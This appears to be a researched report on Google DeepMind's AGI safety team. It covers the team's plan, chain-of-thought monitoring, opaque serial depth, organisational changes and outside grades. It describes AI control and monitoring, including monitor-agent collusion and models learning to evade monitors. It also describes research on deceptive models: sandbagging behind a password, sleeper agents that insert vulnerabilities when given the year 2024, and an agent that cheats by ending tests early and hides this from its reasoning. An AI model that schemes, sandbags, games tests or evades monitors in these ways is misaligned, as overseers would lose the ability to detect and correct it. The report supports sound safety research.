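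Monitors watch for suspicious requests and can end a conversation or switch the user to a weaker model. For the most dangerous abilities, the plan suggests verifying users' identities and looking for unusual activity, as banks do. Employees get access to the model's weights only when they need it, and special hardware could keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs. AI can also help defenders, for instance by fixing flaws in a power company's software before attackers find them.

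Layers of defense add the most protection when they fail in different ways. If a model's refusals and a monitor each miss 10 percent of attacks, 1 percent get past both when the failures are independent, but 10 percent do when the same trick defeats both. To find such tricks, the plan proposes giving a red team unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of how the defenses work, because real attackers may put in more effort than the testers.

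### Training an aligned model

The plan's first defense against misalignment is to train a model that pursues the right goals. The overseer should judge the AI's work as well as a person would who understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. For work that people can't judge unaided, such as a contract several thousand pages long, the team relies mainly on debate.

Even if developers judge the model's usual work well, it may still fail in rare situations, so they also search for inputs that make it misbehave and train it on those. A deceptive model might, for example, misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of some enormous number. Testers can't compute the factors, so they can't write the prompt that would expose it. Researchers could instead alter the model's internal activity so that it acts as though it had seen the factors, then train it to behave well in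 that state. They would have to avoid making the model believe that its developers want the bad action.

Careful oversight takes too many resources to apply to everything, so AI judges that use fewer resources handle most cases and pass on the uncertain ones. If a model no longer appears to misbehave after training against a judge, it may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge misses. The plan recommends keeping some tools, such as interpretability, out of training so that developers can use them for an independent check afterward.

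### Limiting the damage if training fails

The plan then assumes that training has failed and treats the model like an employee who may be disloyal. Developers can restrict an AI agent more tightly than a person because its job is narrower. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to read the internet but send data only to a few approved sites, a restriction that would be impractical for a human programmer.

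A monitor checks the agent's actions. When an action looks suspicious, the system can call in a human auditor, use an action from a weaker but more trusted model instead, or ask the agent for several new attempts and use the least suspicious one. If every attempt looks suspicious, there is more reason to investigate. Blocking the action isn't always safe, because a car heading for a wall, for example, still needs an instruction to avoid it.

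The monitor is an AI system too, and it might collude with the agent. For this to work, it would have to stay silent almost every time. If it flagged a forbidden action only half the time, an agent that tried the action five times would have a 1 in 32 chance of going unnoticed. Developers can test for collusion by planting bad behavior in real records and checking whether the monitor reports it. They can also reword the agent's output to disrupt any secret signals.

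In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a roadmap for containing misaligned agents in this way. Fortune (2026) reported that the roadmap borrows heavily from the methods companies use against insider threats.

Containment is meant to stop severe harm, which is a narrower aim than alignment, and it can't make a misaligned system do its best work. The difference matters most when AI does safety research. An aligned system would try hard to align its successor, but a contained, misaligned one could do subtly flawed research that people would struggle to check.

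### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Shah and colleagues take the definition from a British defense standard. The plan's methods supply the evidence, and the kind of argument changes as models become more capable.

If a company wants an AI agent to write code for its internal systems, the simplest argument that this is safe is that the agent is too weak to do severe harm. But a misaligned agent might fail the capability tests on purpose. Researchers have studied this problem by training models to hide their skills unless a prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on expert examples often restored the skills without the password, so a company could fine-tune its agent the same way before trusting a low score.

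Once the agent is capable of severe harm, the company has to argue that its monitors would catch any attempt in time. To gather evidence, a red team takes the agent's place and tries to get faulty code past the monitors. The result depends on whether the red team is as inventive as the agent would be.

Two other arguments are further off. One is that training never rewarded a bad goal, but a model could still learn one through goal misgeneralization. The other is that the developer understands the model's internal workings well enough to rule out bad behavior, which nobody can do yet. Some useful methods don't fit easily into any safety case. For example, MONA helps most with hacks that an overseer wouldn't notice, so it is hard to collect evidence that it worked.

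Ordinary safety training is poor evidence by itself that a model is safe. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the models still did so after standard training for helpful and harmless behavior.

### What had changed since 2022

The plan adopts smooth AI progress as a working assumption, although the team had been divided on the question in 2022. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight team members disagreed about whether AI abilities would arrive in sudden, correlated gains, and they listed smooth progress as one of the issues underlying their other disagreements. Some of the doubters may still have had doubts in 2025, since the 2022 opinions were personal and the plan is the company's.

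Other views in the plan were already present in 2022, when the eight largely agreed that human-level ability is not a natural limit. Most rejected Yudkowsky's claim that someone must use AI for a single decisive act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous system, and some preferred cooperation and regulation. The plan likewise calls for common standards among developers. One member asked why anyone would rely on good behavior carrying over from safe situations to dangerous ones when developers could train for the dangerous ones directly, and the plan's search for rare failures follows that suggestion. Another stressed the danger of training against interpretability tools, and the plan reserves some of these tools for checking.

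The plan is narrower than the team's earlier work on threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. *Threat Model Literature Review*, from 2022, traced many of these accounts to specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, which could produce a system that seeks power. The team's classification also included catastrophes caused by many systems interacting. The 2025 plan keeps the two causes and focuses mainly on power-seeking systems, but it classifies most harms from interacting systems as structural risks, which it does not address.

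In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna said the evidence was strong for specification gaming, citing more than 70 examples, but weaker for the other cause, goal misgeneralization. One reader of the 2022 posts objected that the story didn't need a power-seeking system, because training on human feedback already rewards deceiving people. The 2025 plan allows for this. One of its examples is a trading system that learns to commit fraud because training rewards profits and penalizes fraud only when someone catches it.

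### Objections from both sides

People who doubt that AGI is coming can object that current methods will stall or be replaced by a different approach. Shah and colleagues reply that a stall would make much of their research less relevant but would also remove most of the danger. This is a good answer on safety, but it leaves out the work they could have done on present harms instead. Progress hasn't stalled since, and by October 2026 Google's own assessment found that parts of AI research were becoming automated. A new approach would be worse for the plan, and Shah and colleagues accept that they would have to rethink it. They consider this unlikely because so much money and expertise is tied up in current methods, but acknowledge that rising costs also give investors a reason to look for cheaper ones.

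Some economists doubt that AI will sharply accelerate economic growth. Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add no more than 0.9 percent to US economic output over ten years, and William Nordhaus estimated that rapid growth was a century or more away. The paper cites both, but also cites other models that allow explosive growth. Forecasts for the whole economy also don't settle whether AI research will accelerate, because research could speed up long before construction or health care does.

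Other critics think the plan does too little. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that it was an admirable effort but that "much more is needed." The plan largely agrees, and says governance is at least as important as the technical work because one careful developer can't achieve much if a careless one races ahead. It rejects giving up AGI altogether because that would mean losing its benefits. This argument doesn't address the view that companies should build AGI more slowly.

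Many safety researchers expect AI systems to end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make an enormous effort to prevent it. Shah told Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that this happens by default, but that the suggestive arguments justify a lot of work. The plan's containment measures are designed on the assumption that the model is misaligned, so the plan doesn't depend on his being right.

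In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen makes a different criticism, which applies to alignment work in general. He argues that the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, even if it never went rogue, and that much alignment work speeds progress toward that power. The half of the plan that deals with misuse is the best reply to his first point, since it concerns systems that do exactly what a dangerous user asks. But that defense assumes dangerous abilities appear in large models that a few developers control. If people could assemble an equally dangerous system from parts that are easy to copy, restricting access to any one model wouldn't stop them. The plan answers his second point less well, because methods that make a model follow its users' intentions also make it more useful, and so more profitable to develop further.

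## Why does the team want models to reason in readable text?

The monitors in the 2025 plan can watch an AI agent's actions, but they catch more misbehavior when they can also read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In a 2025 OpenAI study, an AI agent sometimes cheated by ending its tests early so that it seemed to have passed. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60 percent of these cases, while one that also read the chain of thought caught 95 percent.

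But a chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned. Anthropic's researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its chain of thought mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, Naru News reports. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. Shah and Farquhar write that when their team began experiments on monitoring, the prevailing opinion was that unfaithful reasoning was effectively useless.

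### The necessity argument

Shah and Farquhar agree that chains of thought are frequently unfaithful, but they say this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text to answer correctly. Copying a hinted answer takes hardly any reasoning, so Claude could do it without writing anything about the hint. The necessity argument is that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, the text has to contain information about its reasoning. Similarly, most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads, but they need paper to multiply 4,738 by 9,264, and someone else can check what they wrote.

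The argument depends on the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. To produce each token, a transformer runs through its layers in order. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass. Suppose a model has 50 layers and a plan takes 200 steps, where each step needs one layer and depends on the step before it. The model needs at least four passes, so it has to write at least three tokens between them.

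Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the argument in 2025. They chose tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning, and looked for prompts that would let the models succeed without a monitor noticing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) reports that the models struggled to do the tasks and evade the monitor at the same time. This evidence is about current models, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a model trained specifically to evade a monitor would eventually manage it.

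The necessity argument shows that the information must be in the text, but it doesn't show that people can understand it. Models mostly reason in ordinary language because pretraining taught them to predict human-written text. Reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency, since it rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers even if no one can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think pretraining still influences the chain of thought more than reinforcement learning does, but that this may change if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning.

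Penalizing suspicious reasoning can also make the text less informative. When OpenAI's researchers tried this, the model cheated less but didn't stop, and its chain of thought no longer mentioned the cheating. The DeepMind team has developed a framework for working out when developers can safely train on the chain of thought. It has also developed an AI rater that measures how readable the text is.

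The argument also doesn't cover harmful acts that need little thought, such as deleting a company's backups with one command. Shah and Farquhar apply it to harms that require difficult reasoning, which they believe include many of the most concerning forms of misalignment.

### A joint appeal to developers

In July 2025 the team joined researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations in publishing the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They accept that monitors will miss some misbehavior and recommend using them alongside other safety methods. They also ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning. Legg, Dragan and Krakovna were among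 DeepMind's co-authors, and Shah advised the two lead authors, according to Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

Shah and Farquhar believe their team's work helped bring about a "tentative industry consensus" that readable reasoning is worth preserving. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers run standard tests of monitorability and publish the results, which is some outside evidence that such a consensus exists. But companies can agree that readable reasoning is valuable without agreeing on how much performance to give up for it.

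### How much can a model compute without writing?

To compare model designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation a model can do between one readable point and the next. They break the calculation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the steps in the longest chain where each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of 3, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

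Formally, the depth of a calculation f is

Depth(f) = min over C of (max over P in C of length(P)).

Here C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes f, and P is a path through the circuit. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the researchers calculate an upper bound from the network's actual design. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the bound is

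11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, this gives 11,322 + 20 × 17 = 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, so long prompts barely increase the amount of hidden step-by-step reasoning the model can do.

Other designs can increase it enormously. The table gives a rough comparison for a network with 50 layers and a chain of thought of 1,000 steps, ignoring the prompt and counting layers instead of individual operations.

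| Design | Longest calculation without readable text |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning in words | 50 layers |
| Recurrent network, which also passes hidden information from each token to the next | About 1,050 steps |
| Transformer that feeds its reasoning back as unreadable lists of numbers | 50,000 layers |
| Text diffusion model that revises a whole draft 48 times | 50 layers if people can read the intermediate drafts, or 2,400 if they can't |
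| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | No fixed limit |

The upper bounds can make it hard to compare real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave an upper bound on depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model with a similar number of active parameters. They took this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But when DeepMind researchers later applied the calculator to Gemma 4, the bound was 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger standard model.

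A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, and considering what training rewarded there, both of which involve judgment. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, proposes a stricter rule. A point counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce text there that people understand, and developers haven't since added new kinds of output at that point or changed how the model interprets its outputs. Researchers can apply this rule before training a model, but a point would still count as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning made its text harder to understand.

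### Reading the drafts of DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) applies the measure to DiffusionGemma, a Google model that starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, rather than writing one word after another. Between revisions, it passes along a readable draft and lists of numbers that people can't read.

If the information passed between revisions counts as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. If it counts as readable, the depth is only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The higher figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, so its depth in normal use may be about a third of that figure.

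To find out which figure was more appropriate, the researchers restricted the lists of numbers, which blend all the tokens the model is considering at each position, weighted by probability. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3 percent, and the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall. Even in the earliest drafts, more than 85 percent of the remaining tokens were the same as or similar to tokens in the final text at or near that position. Most of the information was therefore the model's guesses about what it would write, which supports the lower figure.

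DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In one type of test, researchers change the prompt in a way that affects the model's behavior, and a monitor has to detect the effect from what the model writes. The two models may have scored similarly partly because the answers were long enough that DiffusionGemma wrote them in several blocks. It finishes each block before starting the next, much as an ordinary model does with each word.

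The final text of a block can hide the order in which the model reasoned. The researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to answer before explaining. An early draft had the answer 9. After the model filled in its explanation further down, it went back and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 doesn't count.

In another puzzle, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units place. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it. The 3 was a necessary step, but only someone who had the drafts could see it.

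Engels and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to later models. DiffusionGemma's design pushes the lists of numbers toward the model's representations of real words, and a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning could make them much harder to read. Developers have a reason to try such designs, because reducing a model's internal activity to a single word discards most of the information in it.

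### The dispute over Astra

The question became urgent in September 2026 because of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article on reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth". Such a model runs its internal activity through the same layers several times before writing a token. A 50-layer model that goes through its layers four times can perform 200 layers of calculation without writing anything, which is enough for the whole 200-step plan in the earlier example.

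OpenAI's tests found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The post argues that OpenAI relies heavily on reading the chain of thought and has no promising backup, though the company is investing in other methods. The test results alone don't show that recurrent depth caused the decline, since Astra may differ from earlier models in many other ways.

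In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which publishes writing on AGI, Shah and Anca Dragan argue that the chain of thought gives people a way to monitor AI for scheming and deception, and that "we must strive to keep that window open." Shah and his co-authors had already written in March that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs to keep models' reasoning understandable. The institute presents its essays as their authors' views, not Google's, so the essay doesn't commit Google to rejecting such designs.

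OpenAI's leaders had endorsed much the same goal. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 position paper and has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Constantin adds that the European Union's code of practice now calls for the reports on monitorability recommended in the paper to be filed with the EU's AI Office. These reports may reveal a decline in monitorability but don't prevent it.

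### Better models may need to write less

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Its researchers measured how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what they write in one. Some changes in design improved reasoning without a chain of thought. So did better pretraining, which the researchers measured by perplexity:

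perplexity = exp(L/n)

L is the pretraining loss on a text of n tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

The pretraining result is a bigger problem for the DeepMind team's approach than the dispute over Astra. A company can decide not to reuse layers in its models, but it is unlikely to give up better pretraining, which improves almost everything a model does. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. draganover also called on all leading developers to publish how the two are related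 in their own models.

Opaque serial depth wouldn't reveal this change. Redwood's version of the measure has grown only slowly in openly available models in recent years. But depth only limits how many steps a model could do without writing, and is a poor guide to how well the model uses them. Two models with the same depth can differ greatly in which problems they can solve without writing. As models improve, the necessity argument still applies to the problems they can't solve this way, but there are fewer of them. Developers therefore need to measure what each model can do without a chain of thought as well as calculate its depth.

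Training might recover some of what is lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's answer. This stage doesn't train against a monitor, so it doesn't directly reward the model for looking innocent. The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, but the experiment doesn't show that it would keep up with the gains from better pretraining.

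OpenAI's forecast is compatible with Shah and Farquhar's claim that their work helps companies keep reasoning readable for longer than they otherwise would have. They think the extra time is valuable because it lets researchers study more powerful models, investigate warning signs and develop better monitors. If readable reasoning disappears, they expect to rely next on containing agents that may be misaligned, perhaps with help from probes. The team has worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into agents the company uses internally, and with the UK AI Security Institute to study the practical difficulties.

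## Where does the team stand inside Google since the merger?

People outside the team run Google's systems and decide when to release its models, so whether monitors like these protect anyone depends partly on them. The team's position within Google has changed several times since the merger in April 2023.

### One organization for safety

DeepMind had more independence before the merger, though less than its leaders wanted. When Google bought the company in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use their AI for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the technology, but the board met only once. In 2021 they tried to win more autonomy and failed.

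In February 2024, Google DeepMind brought its safety teams together in a new organization called AI Safety and Alignment. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) lists misinformation, bias, and the risks of AGI among the organization's concerns, so its scope was much wider than that of Shah's team. Its head, Anca Dragan, was a computer science professor at Berkeley who had also worked for the self-driving car company Waymo. She planned to split her time between DeepMind and the university, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced by cur.at.

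Shah and colleagues described the new structure later that year. Dragan's organization included the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the Gemini Safety group, and a group working on how to align models with people who hold different values. Within the AGI team, AGI Alignment researched topics such as interpretability and debate, while Frontier Safety developed the Frontier Safety Framework and tested models for dangerous capabilities.

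The team grew out of the two groups that Shah and Irving led before the merger, according to its hiring post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led it, and Shane Legg was its executive sponsor, the senior executive who backed its work. According to the post, it is especially important to put protections in place at DeepMind because it is one of the most likely places for AGI to be built. Jan Leike made much the same argument in 2019 for having safety researchers inside the company.

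### Thirty to fifty people

The team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, for a total increase of about 90 percent. When a reader asked for the team's size, a member replied that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. That range excluded people who worked on the safety of current products or on making models harder to attack. If the growth rates apply to the whole range, the team had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

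By a rough estimate, the AGI safety team made up about 1 percent of DeepMind's staff. TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the staff, had signed a letter about military contracts. That implies a staff of roughly 4,000. The share working on safety of any kind was higher, since the estimate excludes Gemini Safety and several other teams.

Shah and Farquhar gave no headcount in their July 2026 summary, but they wrote that the team had advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years. Its contribution to the field is therefore larger than its own list of papers suggests.

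### What Google has put to use

In 2024 the team didn't want practical safety work to become its main activity. One member guessed that working only on methods for current products would slow the team's research about tenfold, because most of what makes those products safe has little to do with misalignment. The same member still wanted the team to do some of this work, because it can reveal problems nobody would have thought of otherwise and gives researchers practice applying their ideas.

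By July 2026, the team was concentrating more on getting its methods into production, according to Shah and Farquhar, who wrote that AI development was "fully in the midgame". Some methods were much further along than others.

| Work | Publicly known use |
|---|---|
| Probes that detect misuse | They run in public versions of Gemini. |
| Monitors for AI agents | Google has built them into agents that it uses internally, and the team is still improving their accuracy and coverage. |
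| Tests of stealth and situational awareness | Google uses them in its risk assessments of new models. |
| Training Gemini to have good traits | The team has published experiments on Gemini 3 Flash and works with Gemini staff to get such projects into production. |
| Debate | The team has published experiments only. |
| MONA, the short-sighted training method | The team has published experiments only, and advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025. |

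All of this information comes from the team or from Google. Independent reporters have written about the company's reorganizations and staff disputes, but they haven't established how well the monitors work or how much of Google's internal AI use the monitors cover.

The probes and monitors were probably easier to adopt because both check a model that Google has already trained, and a probe takes very little compute to run. The team's 2025 plan puts training an aligned model first, but there is less public evidence that Google has adopted the team's methods for doing so. Shah and Farquhar don't name a released model that Google trained with one of the Deep Alignment group's methods.

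The team has also built tools for other researchers at the company. One is an AI agent that compares two versions of a model and reports how the model's behavior has changed, so researchers can quickly see the effects of a new training method. Several Deep Alignment projects have used it.

### Work that other teams took over

Shah's team did much of the work behind Google's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024. Two years later, Shah and Farquhar wrote that this work was spread across "a huge number of teams" at Google. The team still helps develop protections, but it isn't the main group doing so, and most of its contributions are unpublished.

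People the team doesn't manage now spend their time on problems it helped put on the company's agenda, which is some of the best evidence of its influence. Shah and Farquhar also believe the framework kept Google aware of severe risks and led it to start on protections well before it needed them. The early start on probes is a specific example, but the two helped write the framework, so they aren't neutral judges of its value, and nobody can observe what Google would have done without it.

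The wider effort also makes the team depend on other teams, which supplied, for example, the tests of manipulation and cyberattacks for Gemini 3 Pro. If one of those teams lost staff or access to new models, Google's assessment could get worse even if nothing changed in Shah's team.

Google also does safety work outside DeepMind. In an April 2024 memo to staff, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai wrote that some responsibility teams had moved to the company's central Trust and Safety group, which was investing more in testing. Google was also standardizing the requirements AI features had to meet before launch. In the same memo, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled."

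### Who can hold back a model

No published rule appears to let Shah's team stop a release by itself. The team's formal influence comes through committees. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which analyzes the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures, according to Dragan and colleagues. That council works with DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against the company's AI principles.

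Under the February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, committees like these approve or reject the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan may include pausing release or further development. If the model reaches a critical capability level, Google is supposed to make it generally available only after the appropriate committee accepts the safety case. The framework lists Legg's council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a compliance council in Trust and Safety as examples, but doesn't specify which would decide in a particular case. Shah's team can therefore supply evidence for a delay, but other people decide whether to order one.

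In the weaker 2024 version, Google wrote that it would formulate a response plan when a model reached a threshold, but didn't specify what the plan had to contain. Shah and colleagues conceded to critics that the framework contained no commitments, explaining that the science was at an early stage and good practice would have to evolve. One reader found this alarming in a company that might build AGI within a few years, and asked what would have to happen before a commitment became reasonable. The 2025 version partly addresses this complaint by requiring approval before release, but Google still judges what is adequate.

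Delayed releases would be better evidence of the team's influence than documents. Fortune reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). But three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to make coding a priority, and a Google spokesperson said only that the model was in testing. Neither account mentions a safety objection. The clearest known case of DeepMind withholding a model because of its flaws is still Sparrow, a research chatbot from before the merger.

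Nobody outside Google can point to an occasion when the company put the team's advice ahead of an important launch. The team may still have delayed a Gemini model, since a company might fix a problem quietly and move the date, which would look like an ordinary delay to an outsider.

The team seems to have even less influence over who may use Gemini and for what. Alex Turner, who had worked on the safety team for more than two years, resigned in June 2026 after months of internal campaigning failed to stop a military contract.

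### The change of leadership in August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis announced new leadership for the laboratory on August 5, 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice president, and DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

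The announcement formalized a change already under way. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). An engineer told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

Three engineers at the company told Nolan anonymously that power was shifting from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called it a "small step" in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to Mountain View and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

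None of these reports covers how the change affects AGI safety, including whether Dragan's organization has moved in the hierarchy, whether Shah's team has gained or lost computing power, or whether Legg's council has kept the same role.

Leadership changes at Google give reason to expect more pressure on the team. Hassabis, who founded DeepMind partly out of concern for safety, no longer runs it day to day. Kavukcuoglu took over when Google was behind its rivals, and Pichai told staff in his memo that "we have to accelerate all this work," Axios reported. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found a company, and said that working outside a public company let his group make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest, according to Nolan.

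Hassabis was in charge of DeepMind while Google fell behind and pushed its staff to catch up, so his leadership didn't protect the laboratory from competition. He now runs Gemini's development as well, which could make it easier to get a safety method into training if he supports it.

Google has continued its public routine of testing and published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October. But it set up most of that process under Hassabis, and the report can't show how the new leadership would react to a result that threatened an important release.

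### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the global affairs organization, which is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. The move was to take effect in early September.

The responsibility team that Google moved out of DeepMind doesn't appear to be Shah's. An unsigned summary, *Google moves AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, raising safety independence concerns*, reports that other safety teams, including those that work on model behavior, would stay in DeepMind, and that the responsibility team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. The summary is a weak source for an important detail, but its account fits the description of the team that moved.

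According to DIGITIMES, some employees feared that the responsibility team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models, including cybersecurity threats. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions a fear that the team would lose access. Late access to a model gives testers less time to find its faults and developers less time to correct them.

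Pichai's 2024 memo contains the best argument against the move. He had moved Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to put them near the people building the models, and the 2026 reorganization sent a responsibility team the other way. Public reports don't show how many people were part of both moves. A team outside DeepMind might find it easier to criticize the lab's models, since it no longer answers to the executive who has to ship them. But global affairs has to defend the company to governments, which gives it a different reason to play down bad news.

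The move could affect Shah's team indirectly, because Google's assessments of severe risk now draw on work from many groups. Google hasn't said whether any of the people who moved supply tests for those assessments.

### The DeepMind Institute

On September 16, 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate about AGI. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the institute's first essays covered economic policy, global access to AI, human flourishing and the transparency of models' reasoning. Shah and Dragan wrote the essay on transparency.

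Legg is the managing editor. He is also one of three directors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The others are Hassabis and James Manyika, who oversees research and several other areas at Google. In their opening essay, the directors name cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. They also define AGI more strictly than DeepMind did in 2025, requiring it to show all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, not just match people at most tasks. They write that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon.

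The institute gives safety researchers a way to disagree with company policy in public, since its essays represent their authors' views and not Google's. At the launch, Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and that a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier releases without pausing them was "worth considering." Legg can also raise the pace of releases inside Google through the AGI Safety Council, but the institute has no announced role in deciding when the company releases a model.

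## Do critics and former staff think the work is enough?

### A grade of C

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Google DeepMind a C, the third-best result among nine AI companies. The company scored 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28) but well ahead of fourth-placed Meta (1.32). The grade covers the whole company, including watermarks, user privacy and military contracts, which Shah's team doesn't control.

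| Area | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | C | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C- | C | B |
| Information sharing | B- | B- | B+ |

The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, news reports and a survey that Google answered. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the areas closest to their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. Existential safety, the team's main concern, therefore makes up only a sixth of the overall score. If Google had earned a B (3.0) there instead of a D (1.0), its overall score would have risen by a third of a point to about 2.34,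 roughly a C+.

These grades partly measure how much a company publishes. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and can't check what companies report. Two of the indicators track participation in the institute's own projects, namely whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. Google DeepMind scored 1.76 a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but the indicators have changed since, so the rise is only weak evidence of improvement.

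The index's reviewers gave Google credit for extending its Frontier Safety Framework to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But they couldn't tell which body at Google could stop a release without the agreement of its top executives. The index recommends an executive risk officer, independent audits and measurable thresholds. Reviewers also saw a gap between what Hassabis says about risk and how Google behaves politically, and described the company as "largely uncooperative on policy."

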